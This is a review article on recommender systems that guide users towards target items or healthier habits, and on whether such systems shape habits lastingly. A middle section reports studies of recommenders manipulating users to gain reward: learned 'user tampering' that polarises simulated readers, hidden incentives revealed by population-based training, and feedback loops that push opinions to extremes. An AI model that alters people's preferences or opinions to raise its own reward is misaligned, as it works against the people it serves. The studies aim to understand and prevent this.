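With natural logarithms, the increment of interest is log 0.10 − log 0.02 = log 5, or about 1.61. If the target climbs from 400th place to 60th, the increment of rank is 340. The average acceptance is (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65.

The first two measures assume that the viewer has watched the whole path, and many viewers won't. Out of 1,000 viewers like this one, 700 would accept *WALL-E*, 420 of those would accept *Zootopia*, and 42 of those would accept the target. If the system had shown all 1,000 the target first, 20 would have accepted it. So viewers who finish the path are five times as likely to accept the target, but the total number who accept it roughly doubles, or slightly more than doubles if some of those who left the path accept the target anyway.

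### Why training first produced long, near-identical paths

The researchers train the policy by generating many paths for each person, scoring them, and making the choices in the higher-scoring paths more likely. When Hou and colleagues did this in the standard way, the paths grew to the maximum of ten items within a few hundred updates, and nearly everyone got the same path.

This happened because an extra item raised the score on average, whichever measure they used. Suppose the average film adds 0.3. A typical three-film path then scores 0.9 and a typical ten-film path scores 3.0, while an excellent choice of three films might score 1.3. Early in training, adding more films is the easiest way to raise the score, so the algorithm learns to keep going before it learns which films suit which person. The best possible path may still be a long one, but training settles on long paths of poor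 quality and stays there.

The correction subtracts the average gain from every step. If the average is 0.3, a film that adds 0.3 counts as 0, one that adds 0.5 counts as +0.2, and one that adds 0.1 counts as −0.2. Ten average films then score the same as three, so only films that add more than the average can improve the score. The researchers estimate the average during the first pass through the training data and then keep it fixed.

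They also changed the algorithm to credit each film only with the gains from that point in the path onwards, compared with the average at the same point in other paths for the same person. With both changes, the film paths settled at three to four items.

A version without the centring step had an average acceptance of 0.973 on the film data, higher than the full system's 0.854, but its increment of interest was only 1.24. The simulated viewers would have accepted almost every film, but the films moved them much less towards the target than the full system's did.

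### What the MovieLens result measures

For their main film test, Hou and colleagues used MovieLens-1M, a public collection of about a million ratings from 6,040 people. They compared ProRL with earlier systems, including LLM-IPP and T-PRA, which plan paths with large language models.

| System | Average acceptance | Increment of interest | Increment of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRN | 0.840 | 1.73 | 443 |
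| IPG | 0.446 | 2.25 | 169 |
| LLM-IPP | 0.614 | 2.47 | 663 |
| T-PRA | 0.489 | 2.49 | 355 |
| ProRL | 0.854 | 2.85 | 728 |

The meaning of 2.85 depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't specify. The code that hongruhou89 published as *ProRL* uses PyTorch, a software library whose standard logarithm is the natural one. If the paper uses it too, ProRL's paths typically multiplied the estimated probability of accepting the target by e^2.85, or about 17, compared with about 12 for T-PRA. In base 10, ProRL's factor would be about 700. Even after a 17-fold increase, a target that started with a 0.1% chance of being accepted would have only a 1.7% chance.

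No person received any of these recommendations. The responses came from a simulator trained on past logs, which had also supplied the rewards during ProRL's training. Hou and colleagues therefore also scored the paths with three simulators that ProRL had not trained on. The ranking of the systems was more reliable than the size of the effect. On the film data, ProRL still had the highest increment of interest. It multiplied the probability of accepting the target by a factor 44% higher than the best rival's on the original simulator, and 5%, 9% and 46% higher on the other three. Results varied more for Steam, an online shop for computer games, where the same paths multiplied that probability by about 3.1 on the original simulator, 1.2 on one of the others and 3.9 on another.

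All four simulators share a more basic problem because they learned from people who were not following a guidance path. In such logs, people who watch *Zootopia* may go on to watch other comedies because they already liked comedy. A simulator trained on the logs will raise its estimate for *Walter Mitty* once *Zootopia* appears in the history, whether or not watching one film makes anyone want the other. A science-fiction fan who watched *Zootopia* because it was at the top of the screen may be no fonder of comedy afterwards. To find out whether the path changes what people want, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others. They would also need a longer study to find out whether it changes habits.

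Hou and colleagues drew their targets at random from items the person had not tried. In practice the platform would choose them, and the paper opens with the example of a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue. The lay summary of *ProRL* on the conference website also uses jazz but compares the system to a thoughtful friend who starts with songs close to your taste. The method would be the same in both cases, but the streaming service has a financial reason to promote jazz that a friend presumably would not have.

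Most work on guidance doesn't clearly specify how to choose targets, as Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*. Their own system sets targets that lead people towards less popular items, so that more sellers and creators get a share of the attention. That is a public-spirited reason, but the person being guided still has no say in the target. (Whether accepting each step amounts to consenting to the whole path is a separate question.)

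### Coaching towards the person's own goal

In the coaching model of Vandeputte (2022), in *The Coaching Scenario*, the person has a goal, such as a healthier diet, and the recommender suggests small changes to choices the person has already made. The person first proposes an item. The coach may suggest a substitute, and the person accepts or refuses it. If the person accepts a swap from item i to item j, their future choices shift:

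new share of i = (1 − λ) × old share of i

new share of j = old share of j + λ × old share of i

The person's learning rate, λ (lambda), is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose crisps make up 40% of a woman's afternoon snacks and nuts 10%, and λ is 0.1. After she accepts one swap from crisps to nuts, the shares are 36% and 14%. After ten accepted swaps, they are about 14% and 36%. If she refuses a swap, the shares don't change.

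The coach needs to balance how much a swap would help against how likely she is to accept it. A simple version multiplies the two. Replacing crisps with raw carrots might improve her nutrition score by 8 points but have a 5% chance of acceptance, for an expected gain of 0.4 points. Nuts might improve it by only 3 points but have a 40% chance, for an expected gain of 1.2, so the coach suggests nuts. If she keeps refusing them, it can lower its estimate of that chance and try something else. As she improves, she proposes crisps less often, and the coach starts suggesting swaps for whatever she chooses instead.

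Vandeputte compared several policies by how much they improved the score with a limited number of suggestions. When that number was large, policies did better if they adapted to the individual and planned ahead, for instance by suggesting a modest swap that makes a better one possible later. The tests used real data on what people eat, but the model simulated their responses to suggestions. The model also assumes a value for λ, which sets how much accepting a swap changes later eating. A health service would want to know this value, because at λ = 0 people accept swaps but go back to crisps the next day. Only a study of real eaters could show what λ is or whether it stays the same for months.

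A goal should be hard enough to bring steady improvement, but not so hard that it injures or discourages the person. InspiRE, the system described in Yürüten's *Recommender Systems for Healthy Behavior Change* (2017), chooses goals using records of how people's behaviour changed after earlier interventions. One dataset covered the daily steps of 83 people who took part in a social intervention, and another covered the snacking of 73 people who received messages. Yürüten judged the resulting recommendations effective and feasible. These records suit the task better than film ratings because they show what people did after someone tried to change their behaviour.

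### Step goals that move with the person

Researchers have tested step-by-step guidance on people most directly with daily step goals. Many programmes set everyone the same goal of 10,000 steps, which discourages someone who walks 4,000 and is too easy for someone who walks 12,000. *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative that sets each day's goal from a percentile of the person's own recent step counts.

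*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* gives the example of a participant whose daily step counts over the last nine days, from lowest to highest, were 1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, 5,890, 6,402, 7,301 and 10,103. The system takes the 60th percentile, which is the sixth value, 5,890, and rounds it up to a goal of 5,900. The participant had reached 5,900 steps on three of the nine days, so the goal is demanding but within their recent range.

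Each new day replaces the oldest one. Suppose the oldest count is 5,890. If the participant now walks 7,000 steps, the sixth value becomes 6,402 and the next goal is 6,425. If the participant instead walks only 2,000 steps, the sixth value is 5,552 and the goal drops to 5,575. The rule does not account for why someone walked less, so a week of flu lowers the goal just as a loss of interest would. The goal rises again once the person recovers.

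*The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* is a protocol for a four-month study in which some participants also received praise and a reward point whenever they met the day's goal. A later trial, WalkIT Arizona, followed 500 adults for a year and compared adaptive with fixed goals and immediate with delayed payments. According to ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022), the group with adaptive goals and immediate rewards did best, and adaptive goals helped participants start daily activity 50% more than fixed goals did.

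CalFit, an iPhone app, uses a more elaborate method and doesn't pay people for meeting goals. It uses all of a person's past steps and goals to model how they respond to a goal, including how reaching one makes them more likely to reach the next. It then picks the series of goals that should lead to the most walking. The app refits the model every week, so it can lower the goals of someone who has stalled and raise them for someone who has room to improve. In Just Walk, another app, the goals varied partly at random, from the person's usual number of steps up to 2.5 times as many, which helped researchers learn how each person responds. *Smartphone-Based Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a systematic review, reports early gains of 2,650 or 1,500 steps a day for Just Walk, depending on the statistical model.

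Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, tested CalFit on 64 university staff for ten weeks. Everyone had the same rising goals in the first week. After that, 34 people received adaptive goals and 30 had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps. By the tenth week, daily steps had fallen by 390 in the adaptive group and by 1,350 in the fixed-goal group, a difference of 960 steps a day (95% confidence interval 90 to 1,830).

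So the adaptive goals slowed a decline but did not lead people to walk more than they had at the start. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the novelty of the app had inflated the first week's counts, but had no earlier measurements to check this. The two groups' step counts began to diverge in the sixth week. In the last week, people with adaptive goals met them 34% of the time, compared with 19% for those with the fixed goal. That fits the idea that success keeps people trying, although people also meet lower goals more often.

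The comparison also can't separate the effect of adapting a goal from the effect of making it easier. Participants averaged about 7,300 steps in the first week, so 10,000 was a large jump for many. A third group with a fixed but realistic goal, say 8,000 steps, would have shown whether the weekly adjustments added anything. YourMove is a larger test of continual adaptation. Its protocol, *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, describes software that adapts its support as people try to form a walking habit. The trial compares their weekly physical activity at 12 months with that of people in a programme modelled on standard workplace wellness programmes.

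### When the person wants something else

Software can use step counts to detect a stall or an improvement, but the counts may not reveal a change in what the person wants. Someone who takes up swimming because of a sore knee will walk less, and the percentile rule will respond by setting a lower goal, even though the person no longer wants a step goal. The rule also has no end point, so a person who is content with 8,000 steps a day will keep getting goals a little above their typical daily count.

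ProRL and IPG take the target as given. A viewer who decides she has had enough of comedy can decline the next film, but the software will look for another way to reach the same target until the company changes it. In Vandeputte's model the goal is a score, so someone who wants to eat less salt instead of fewer calories needs a different score, but the method of choosing swaps can stay the same.

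In *A Goal-Based Approach for Persuasive Health-Behaviour Recommender Systems*, Habets and Coninx propose asking patients to state their long-term goals directly. The software would then offer a choice of short-term goals between the patient's current behaviour and the long-term goal, and recommend meals or exercises to fit. Their example is a patient with obesity and high blood pressure who is focusing on losing weight. Low-salt products would be medically sound to recommend, but the patient may well reject them, and a record of rejected products would not show why. If the patient later decides to work on blood pressure, the short-term goals and recommendations change too. Habets and Coninx are using this design to develop a diet-management app but have not yet tested whether it helps people change.

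## Can a system shape habits that nobody asked it to shape?

Guidance paths and step goals start with a target that somebody has chosen, but a recommender might also lead people into new habits without one. Software that maximises engagement over months could produce whichever habits increase engagement most. Software that only predicts the next click could also shape habits, if people's tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. Most research on both possibilities consists of mathematical models and simulations.

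### The incentive argument

The argument that long-term systems will shape habits has four premises:

1. Recommendations affect what people do later.
2. Some habits yield more engagement than others.
3. A system with a long horizon therefore earns more reward by producing those habits.
4. Training can find recommendations that produce them without anyone intending it.

Suppose a woman watches a varied mix of programmes, and each session produces 5 units of engagement. The recommender could push crime series instead. She would be less interested at first, and each of the first four sessions would produce 3 units. By then she would be in the habit of watching crime series, and every later session would produce 8 units.

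| Sessions counted | Varied programmes | Pushing crime series |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 28 |
| 7 | 35 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |

With a horizon of six sessions, pushing produces 28 units of engagement, compared with 30 for leaving her tastes alone. With a horizon of seven, pushing produces 36, compared with 35. The same software, with the same measure of engagement, would therefore do best to change her tastes only at the longer horizon. A company might lengthen the horizon for a good reason, such as to stop rewarding clickbait that people regret.

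Many reinforcement learning systems count future rewards without a fixed cut-off. They multiply each reward by a discount factor once for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a unit of engagement two sessions away is worth 0.81. Pushing loses 2 units in each of the first four sessions and gains 3 in each session after that. Over an unlimited future, it increases the discounted total if the discount factor is above the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.80.

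Pushing can also leave the company worse off however long it waits. If three in eight viewers cancelled their subscriptions after the fourth session, the other five would bring in 40 units a session. All eight brought in the same amount before, so the company would never recover its early losses.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how training could accidentally produce a recommender that shapes its users' habits, even if its designers set it to optimize only immediate results. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

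In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough training, and hidden otherwise. Designers may mistake a hidden incentive for an absent one, then reveal it by switching training methods.

One of the paper's tests is a game in which a program chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only the current round's points, so it should always defect, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it did.

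They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more points later, even though each copy's own objective still counted only points from the current round. The replacement step had favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

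Selection wasn't the only cause of cooperation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any population. The program usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate when its previous cooperation was paying off, which made cooperating look better than it was. This happened only when the program began from a particular starting point.

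Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article always raised their interest in that type, and readers used the service more when they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it.

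The researchers stress that readers change "by construction", so the experiment tests only whether the training method makes the change larger. The pattern also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests. Some of the gain may therefore have come from losing readers who were hard to predict, rather than from changing anyone's habits. The researchers also tried a remedy that moved each program between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier choices. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

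### User tampering

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender using reinforcement learning could learn to pick items for their long-term influence on the user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this behavior as user tampering. In its causal diagram, a recommendation changes a person's interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward through that path. A system "exploits" it if the policy it learns differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not change interests.

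Researchers had already proposed fixes for a related problem, in which software interferes with its own reward function. Several of those fixes require that the software's observations carry no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender can't meet this condition, since it learns what to recommend from people's responses. (Penalties on induced preference shifts are another proposed remedy.)

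Their simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The program makes 30 recommendations to a user and gets one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each time a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on an article from their own side rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this simplified rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

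With left-wing users, the program spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it mainly showed left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it did the same with the sides reversed. A rough calculation shows how this can bring more clicks overall. If left-wing users had a 40% chance of clicking each left-wing article, 30 of them would bring about 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised that chance to 75%, those ten would bring about one click and the next 20 left-wing articles would bring 15, for a total of about 16.

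The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists, so the centrist user serves as a comparison. The program just showed that user what they already liked. It also used the three-stage strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in its training.

However, a much simpler policy earned a similar number of clicks by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. About a third of those random articles came from the opposing side, so this policy also polarised people a little, and the comparison can't isolate how much the tampering added. Still, the program settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it, although it could have done nearly as well without it.

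Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably reaches the best policy eventually. Commercial systems mostly use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might miss a tampering policy even where one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans also acknowledge that their environment was highly abstract. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, later trained programs with rewards for polarising or depolarising simulated users. Sparr states explicitly that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation happens now, or that current systems could do it.

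### Drift without a plan

A short-sighted recommender can shift people through feedback alone. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 (against) and +1 (in favour). Every article is either −1 or +1. After each one,

new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article,

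where the three weights add up to 1. Readers prefer articles that agree with them:

chance of a click = ½ + ½ × opinion × article.

The recommender usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far and occasionally shows the other. It never estimates how an article will affect later clicks.

In an example with invented weights α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, a reader starts at 0.2. She clicks on 60% of the articles in favour and 40% of those against, so the recommender soon shows her more of the first group. One such article moves her to 0.28, and a second moves her to about 0.34. The table shows where she ends up on average.

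| Share of articles against | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 66% |
| 0% | 0.47 | 73% |

Her opinion becomes more extreme and the click rate rises with it. Adding randomness moderates her opinion but reduces clicks, a trade-off that Rossi and colleagues found in their own simulations. If a few chance clicks at the start led the recommender to show her only articles against, her opinion would settle at −0.2. She would then click on 60% of those articles and only 40% of the others, so the recommender's choice would seem right from the log.

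In that model her initial opinion keeps pulling her back, which limits the drift. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies models without such a pull. In its simulation, interest in an item rises after a click and falls after a skip. The paper proves that under fairly mild conditions, interest in any item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extreme. Even random recommendations have this effect, though slowly, so the recommender controls only the speed. Of the paper's five algorithms, the one that drove interest to extremes fastest always showed the items whose appeal grew most with exposure, and it also maximised clicks in the long run. Under these assumptions, a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one push people in much the same direction.

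In a more recent theoretical model from Lankireddy and colleagues, each item shown shifts a person's tastes a little, with later items having less effect. If the recommender chooses mostly at random, the person ends up with the same tastes wherever they started. If it mostly shows the items it predicts they will like, their tastes can settle in one of several places, depending partly on early activity. In either case, the system's estimate eventually matches the person's tastes, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that a recommender left those tastes unchanged.

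A survey that reports only the overall distribution of opinions can miss changes in individual opinions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) presents a model in which recommendations strongly affect individual opinions while the distribution stays the same.

### Horizons, noise and weak influence

Few people would dispute that recommendations have some influence on later behaviour, but its strength matters. If pushing crime series worked on only half of the viewers, and the rest went back to yielding 5 units, it would take ten sessions to pay off instead of seven. If it worked on a quarter, it would take fifteen. (How strongly commercial feeds influence real people is a question for experiments.)

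The horizon in the example is also short because the habit forms in four sessions. If it took 66 daily sessions, the median time that Lally and colleagues found for simple healthy actions, the early losses would add up to 132 units and pushing would come out ahead only after 110 days. A month-long test would show only losses. This makes a system less likely to push habits that form slowly and bring losses at first, but it doesn't prevent the system from encouraging habits that bring gains from the first day. If cliffhangers already get the most clicks, a short-sighted system will show them anyway.

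Many deployed systems are short-sighted, though there are exceptions such as Twitter's notification system. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) reports that many recommenders in production simply show the items with the highest scores. According to *RecoMind* (2025), moving an industrial system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky.

Engineers at Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images, looked for behaviour within a single day that predicted lasting use. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits are a poor training signal because they are sparse, delayed and hard to credit to any one recommendation. The engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became active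 on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Given one person who made this change and one who didn't, the engineers' model picked out the one who did 65% to 70% of the time.

Saving images, following chains of related images and exploring several subjects in depth predicted a shift to regular use. Light browsing across many categories predicted the opposite, after the engineers accounted for how much people had seen. The engineers then rewarded the ranking system when a recommendation led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session. The system didn't need to optimise over a long period, because they had already worked out which short-term behaviour went with regular use. The company wanted people to return more often, but nobody asked for a particular viewing habit.

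The profitable habit at Pinterest doesn't seem to be narrow. Another reward gave double weight to training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike their established interests. In a live test, the proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. So the second premise may well be true even though the incentive, unlike in the crime series example, is to broaden people's tastes. These correlations don't establish that saving an image causes anyone to return, since people who save images may already have been planning to.

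Most of the gains in Pinterest's live tests were between 0.1% and 0.5%. A month-long test on 1.5% of the platform's traffic can detect effects this small, but a program learning from one person's sessions hardly could. One early change penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention declined among less active users. This effect was unintended and bad for the company, and the engineers had to adjust the rule.

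Company experiments may also have some of the same effects as a long horizon, even if each ranking rule considers only the next click. A company that tries many rules and keeps those that bring people back is running something like population-based training, with engineers doing the selection. The surviving rules could be the ones that build habits of use. This is an analogy with the simulations of Krueger and colleagues, who didn't test it on a real company.

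Finding a multi-step plan is harder than comparing a few finished rules. With 20 kinds of programme, there are 160,000 ways to choose one kind for each of four sessions, and the reward comes only after the fourth. The system in the user-tampering study had only three sources to choose from and could practise on simulated people as often as necessary.

### The rules that simulated people follow

The models' results depend heavily on their designers' assumptions about how people change. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), simulated users choose items according to their own preferences, so the system's recommendations alone don't determine what they consume.

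*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can resist a recommender's influence. Whenever someone's opinion has moved too far from where it started, they become less likely to click. Their chance of clicking might fall from 80% to 40%, for example, and then to 20%. If the recommendations and the opinions of friends stay far enough from the person's starting point, that chance falls towards zero and the recommender loses its direct influence. Resisting in this way requires people to notice their own drift, which may be difficult when it is gradual.

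| Model | What changes a person | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Each article shown raises interest in its type | Interest in other types falls to compensate |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | An opposing article raises clicks on the person's own side | A maximum click chance of 75% |
| Rossi and colleagues | Each article shown pulls opinion towards it | A pull back to the initial opinion |
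| Jiang and colleagues | A click raises interest and a skip lowers it | Nothing, if the item keeps appearing |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Each item shown pulls tastes towards it | Later items have less effect |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Clicked items and friends pull opinion towards them | A pull back to the initial opinion, and fewer clicks |

None of these models includes a cue, so they describe changes in taste or opinion more than habits in the strict sense. Some also contradict each other. A right-wing article makes a left-wing reader more left-wing in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but moves the same reader to the right in the model of Rossi and colleagues. A program that had learned to polarise this reader in the first model would moderate them in the second by showing the same articles.

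## Do systems built to improve habits produce lasting change?

Researchers program how simulated people change, so testing whether a system changes habits requires data from real people. Researchers have used step counters and electricity meters to test systems meant to help people walk more or use less energy. Many of these programmes bring modest improvements while they are running. Whether the improvements last is harder to say, partly because papers use words like "effective" for four different outcomes.

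Suppose an app suggests that a man walk for ten minutes after lunch. He might accept the suggestion, which is all that many recommenders record. He might walk more during the study. He might still be walking more months after the suggestions stop, which is what a persistence test measures. Or the walk might become automatic, prompted by finishing lunch. None of these outcomes guarantees the next. He might accept the suggestion and stay at his desk, or he might keep walking for a year because he has bought a dog, without the walk after lunch ever becoming automatic.

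Step counts don't show whether someone walks out of habit or for another reason, such as having a dog. To measure automaticity, researchers have to ask people how automatic an action feels, as Lally and colleagues did, or change the setting and see whether the behaviour changes too, as in the cinema experiments. The trials of energy and activity systems have mostly measured energy use and step counts instead.

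### Saving energy

Some energy recommenders fit the difficulty of their advice to the person, and the evidence for them mainly concerns acceptance. Alain Starke and colleagues built theirs on the Rasch model, which places people and energy-saving measures on one scale:

chance that a person takes a measure = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Energy-saving measures range in difficulty from switching off lights to insulating a roof. A person has a 50% chance of taking a measure whose difficulty equals their ability, and a 27% chance if it is one unit harder. The software estimates ability from what the household already does and suggests measures of about the right difficulty. In online studies, people who received matched advice found choosing easier and took on more measures. However, those results are based on people's choices and their own reports, not on meter readings.

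Social Power, a Swiss app, connected to households' electricity meters. Wemyss and colleagues (2018) put neighbours in two cities into teams. From February to May 2016, some teams worked together towards a 10% saving, while others tried to save more than the other city. The table combines both cities' results from slides by Wemyss (2019). It shows how much each group's consumption changed from its own earlier level, with the number of households in brackets.

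| Group | During the challenge | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Competing teams | −8.7% (24) | −5.4% (21) |
| Collaborating teams | −8.1% (22) | −4.7% (21) |
| Comparison households | about +1% (46) | −0.6% (40) |

After the energy-saving challenge, a little under half of the gap in average consumption between players and comparison households remained, but there were too few households for the researchers to distinguish it from chance. *Empowering households to energy sufficiency through co-designed app-based community energy challenges* gives the usual summary, that the savings did not last the year. Francesca Cellina reached a more pessimistic conclusion in her later doctoral thesis, *Home Sweet Energy-Sufficient Home*, which followed the same households' consumption over several years. She estimated that they saved 9.23% during the challenge, but afterwards their consumption returned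 to its earlier level or rose above it.

Cellina found the same pattern with enCompass, another Swiss app, which 55 volunteer households used for a year. As Koroleva, Melenhorst and colleagues explain in *Designing an integrated socio-technical behaviour change system for energy saving*, the app showed the month's electricity allowance as a battery that drained as the household used power, and offered tips for saving it. Consumption fell by 4.95% during the programme, and by 14.46% in homes that did not use electricity for heating. A year after the programme ended, the effect had disappeared.

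The Social Power team suspected that households had relapsed because experts had designed the challenge without them, so it designed the next version, Social Power Plus, with residents. Cellina and Gerosa evaluated it with about 200 volunteer households in 2022. Savings averaged nearly 5% over the year, but fell from up to 11% in the first quarter to negligible levels in the last quarters. Involving residents in the design didn't prevent relapse, though it may have been worthwhile for other reasons. Cellina and Gerosa recommend relying less on apps and more on getting communities to question what counts as normal household routine.

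The best persistence test in this field used mailed letters, a much older technology. Opower, an American company, mails households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied a programme that began in October 2008. After two years, a randomly chosen group of the households receiving reports stopped getting them, and the researchers tracked everyone's consumption for about two more years. Because the households that stopped did not choose to, their later consumption shows how much of the earlier reports' effect lasted.

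According to the published version, *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, energy savings decayed by only 10% to 20% a year once the home energy reports stopped. At those rates, 64% to 81% of the effect remains after two years, and 33% to 59% after five. When the first few reports arrived, people cut their energy use sharply, then backslid. These cycles weakened as more reports arrived, though people were still responding to them after two years.

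The results may differ because the reports continued for two years, while people used the apps for only a few months. The size of the trials also matters. *Behavioural interventions to tackle the energy crisis* (Blasco, Alt and Gangl, 2023) cites an analysis of 52 studies in which messages with energy-saving information cut consumption by an average of 2% to 4%. A saving that small would be hard to detect in a study of 55 households, so the Swiss projects could have missed a lasting effect of 2%.

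Even the Opower result doesn't establish that people formed habits. Lasting savings could come from new habits, continued effort or new equipment, and meter readings alone can't show which. For example, a household that replaces an old fridge in response to a report will use less electricity for years without anyone changing their daily routine.

### Moving more

*NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes one of the largest activity recommenders in use, which chooses messages for users of Healthy 365, an app run by Singapore's Health Promotion Board. Over 12 weeks, the researchers compared 84,764 users who received messages with 84,903 similar users who did not. Those who received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, 6.17% more than the 2,909 averaged by the others. They also did 50.6 minutes of exercise of at least moderate intensity a week, compared with 47.0.

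The system sent 1.12 million messages over the 12 weeks, or about 13 per person, and people opened 13.1% of them. A gain of 180 steps a day looks surprisingly large when people opened fewer than two messages each on average, although they can read a notification without opening it. Users who opened at least three messages walked 4,445 steps a day, while those who opened none walked 2,491. This may only be because active people are more interested in messages about walking.

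Chiam and colleagues, who worked for the company that built the system, call the differences "sustained and persistent" because the step gain was significant in each of the 12 weeks. But the messages continued throughout, so the study can't show whether the gain lasted after the programme ended.

A meta-analysis from July 2026 looks specifically at what happens afterwards. Zeng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity*, found 17 randomised trials, with 8,990 adults, that measured activity both at the end of a digital programme and at least once later. They expressed the effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly

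g = (average in the programme group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

For example, if people's daily steps had a standard deviation of 3,000, a g of 0.14 would mean about 420 extra steps a day.

| When the trials measured activity | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of the programme | 0.14 | 0.001 to 0.281 |
| Up to 3 months later | 0.16 | −0.012 to 0.333 |
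| 3 to 6 months later | 0.15 | −0.039 to 0.336 |
| More than 6 months later | 0.13 | −0.002 to 0.264 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, but the estimates barely change. The interval only just excludes zero at the end of the programme and only just includes it more than six months later, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the effect disappears. The effect seems small from the start, and the trials are too few and too varied to establish whether it lasts. Zeng and colleagues also found no clear evidence of a steady decline over time.

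Not all of the later measurements test whether change lasts without the system, either. Researchers often left people with access to the app, website or activity tracker after the programme ended, or did not report whether they had. Zeng and colleagues judged only one of the 17 trials to have a low risk of bias.

Narrower reviews have found mixed results. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity* covers apps that use points, levels and other game elements to encourage people with heart disease to exercise. About two and a half months after these programmes ended, the effect was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which is small but fairly well established. *Mobile Phone Messaging–Based Interventions to Improve Physical Activity in Patients With Cancer* found four trials of text messages in which people reported their own activity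 at follow-up, and the combined effect was −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.14). The effects of games may last better than those of messages, but the two reviews also covered different patients, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

### Eating better

Eating habits are harder to study because wristbands don't record what people eat. Nutrilize, a German nutrition app, compares the nutrients in the meals people record with recommended amounts and suggests recipes to make up for any shortfall. An app like this collects no data on what people eat once they stop recording meals, and they may be most likely to stop when they are eating badly. The remaining records would then make the group's diet look better than it is.

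Forberger, Reisch and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, reviewed 68 articles on diet and activity, more than half of them about food recommenders. The articles contained 94 evaluations with users, of which 68 were positive and 26 were mixed, negative or found no difference. But the evaluations differed too much in design and in what they measured for Forberger and colleagues to draw firm conclusions about effectiveness. Researchers also often tested a system on people other than those they had built it for. For example, a system designed for people at risk of obesity might work in a trial with healthy students but not for the people at risk.

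For food, then, the gap between accepting a suggestion and changing a diet is still largely unexplored.

### What personalisation adds

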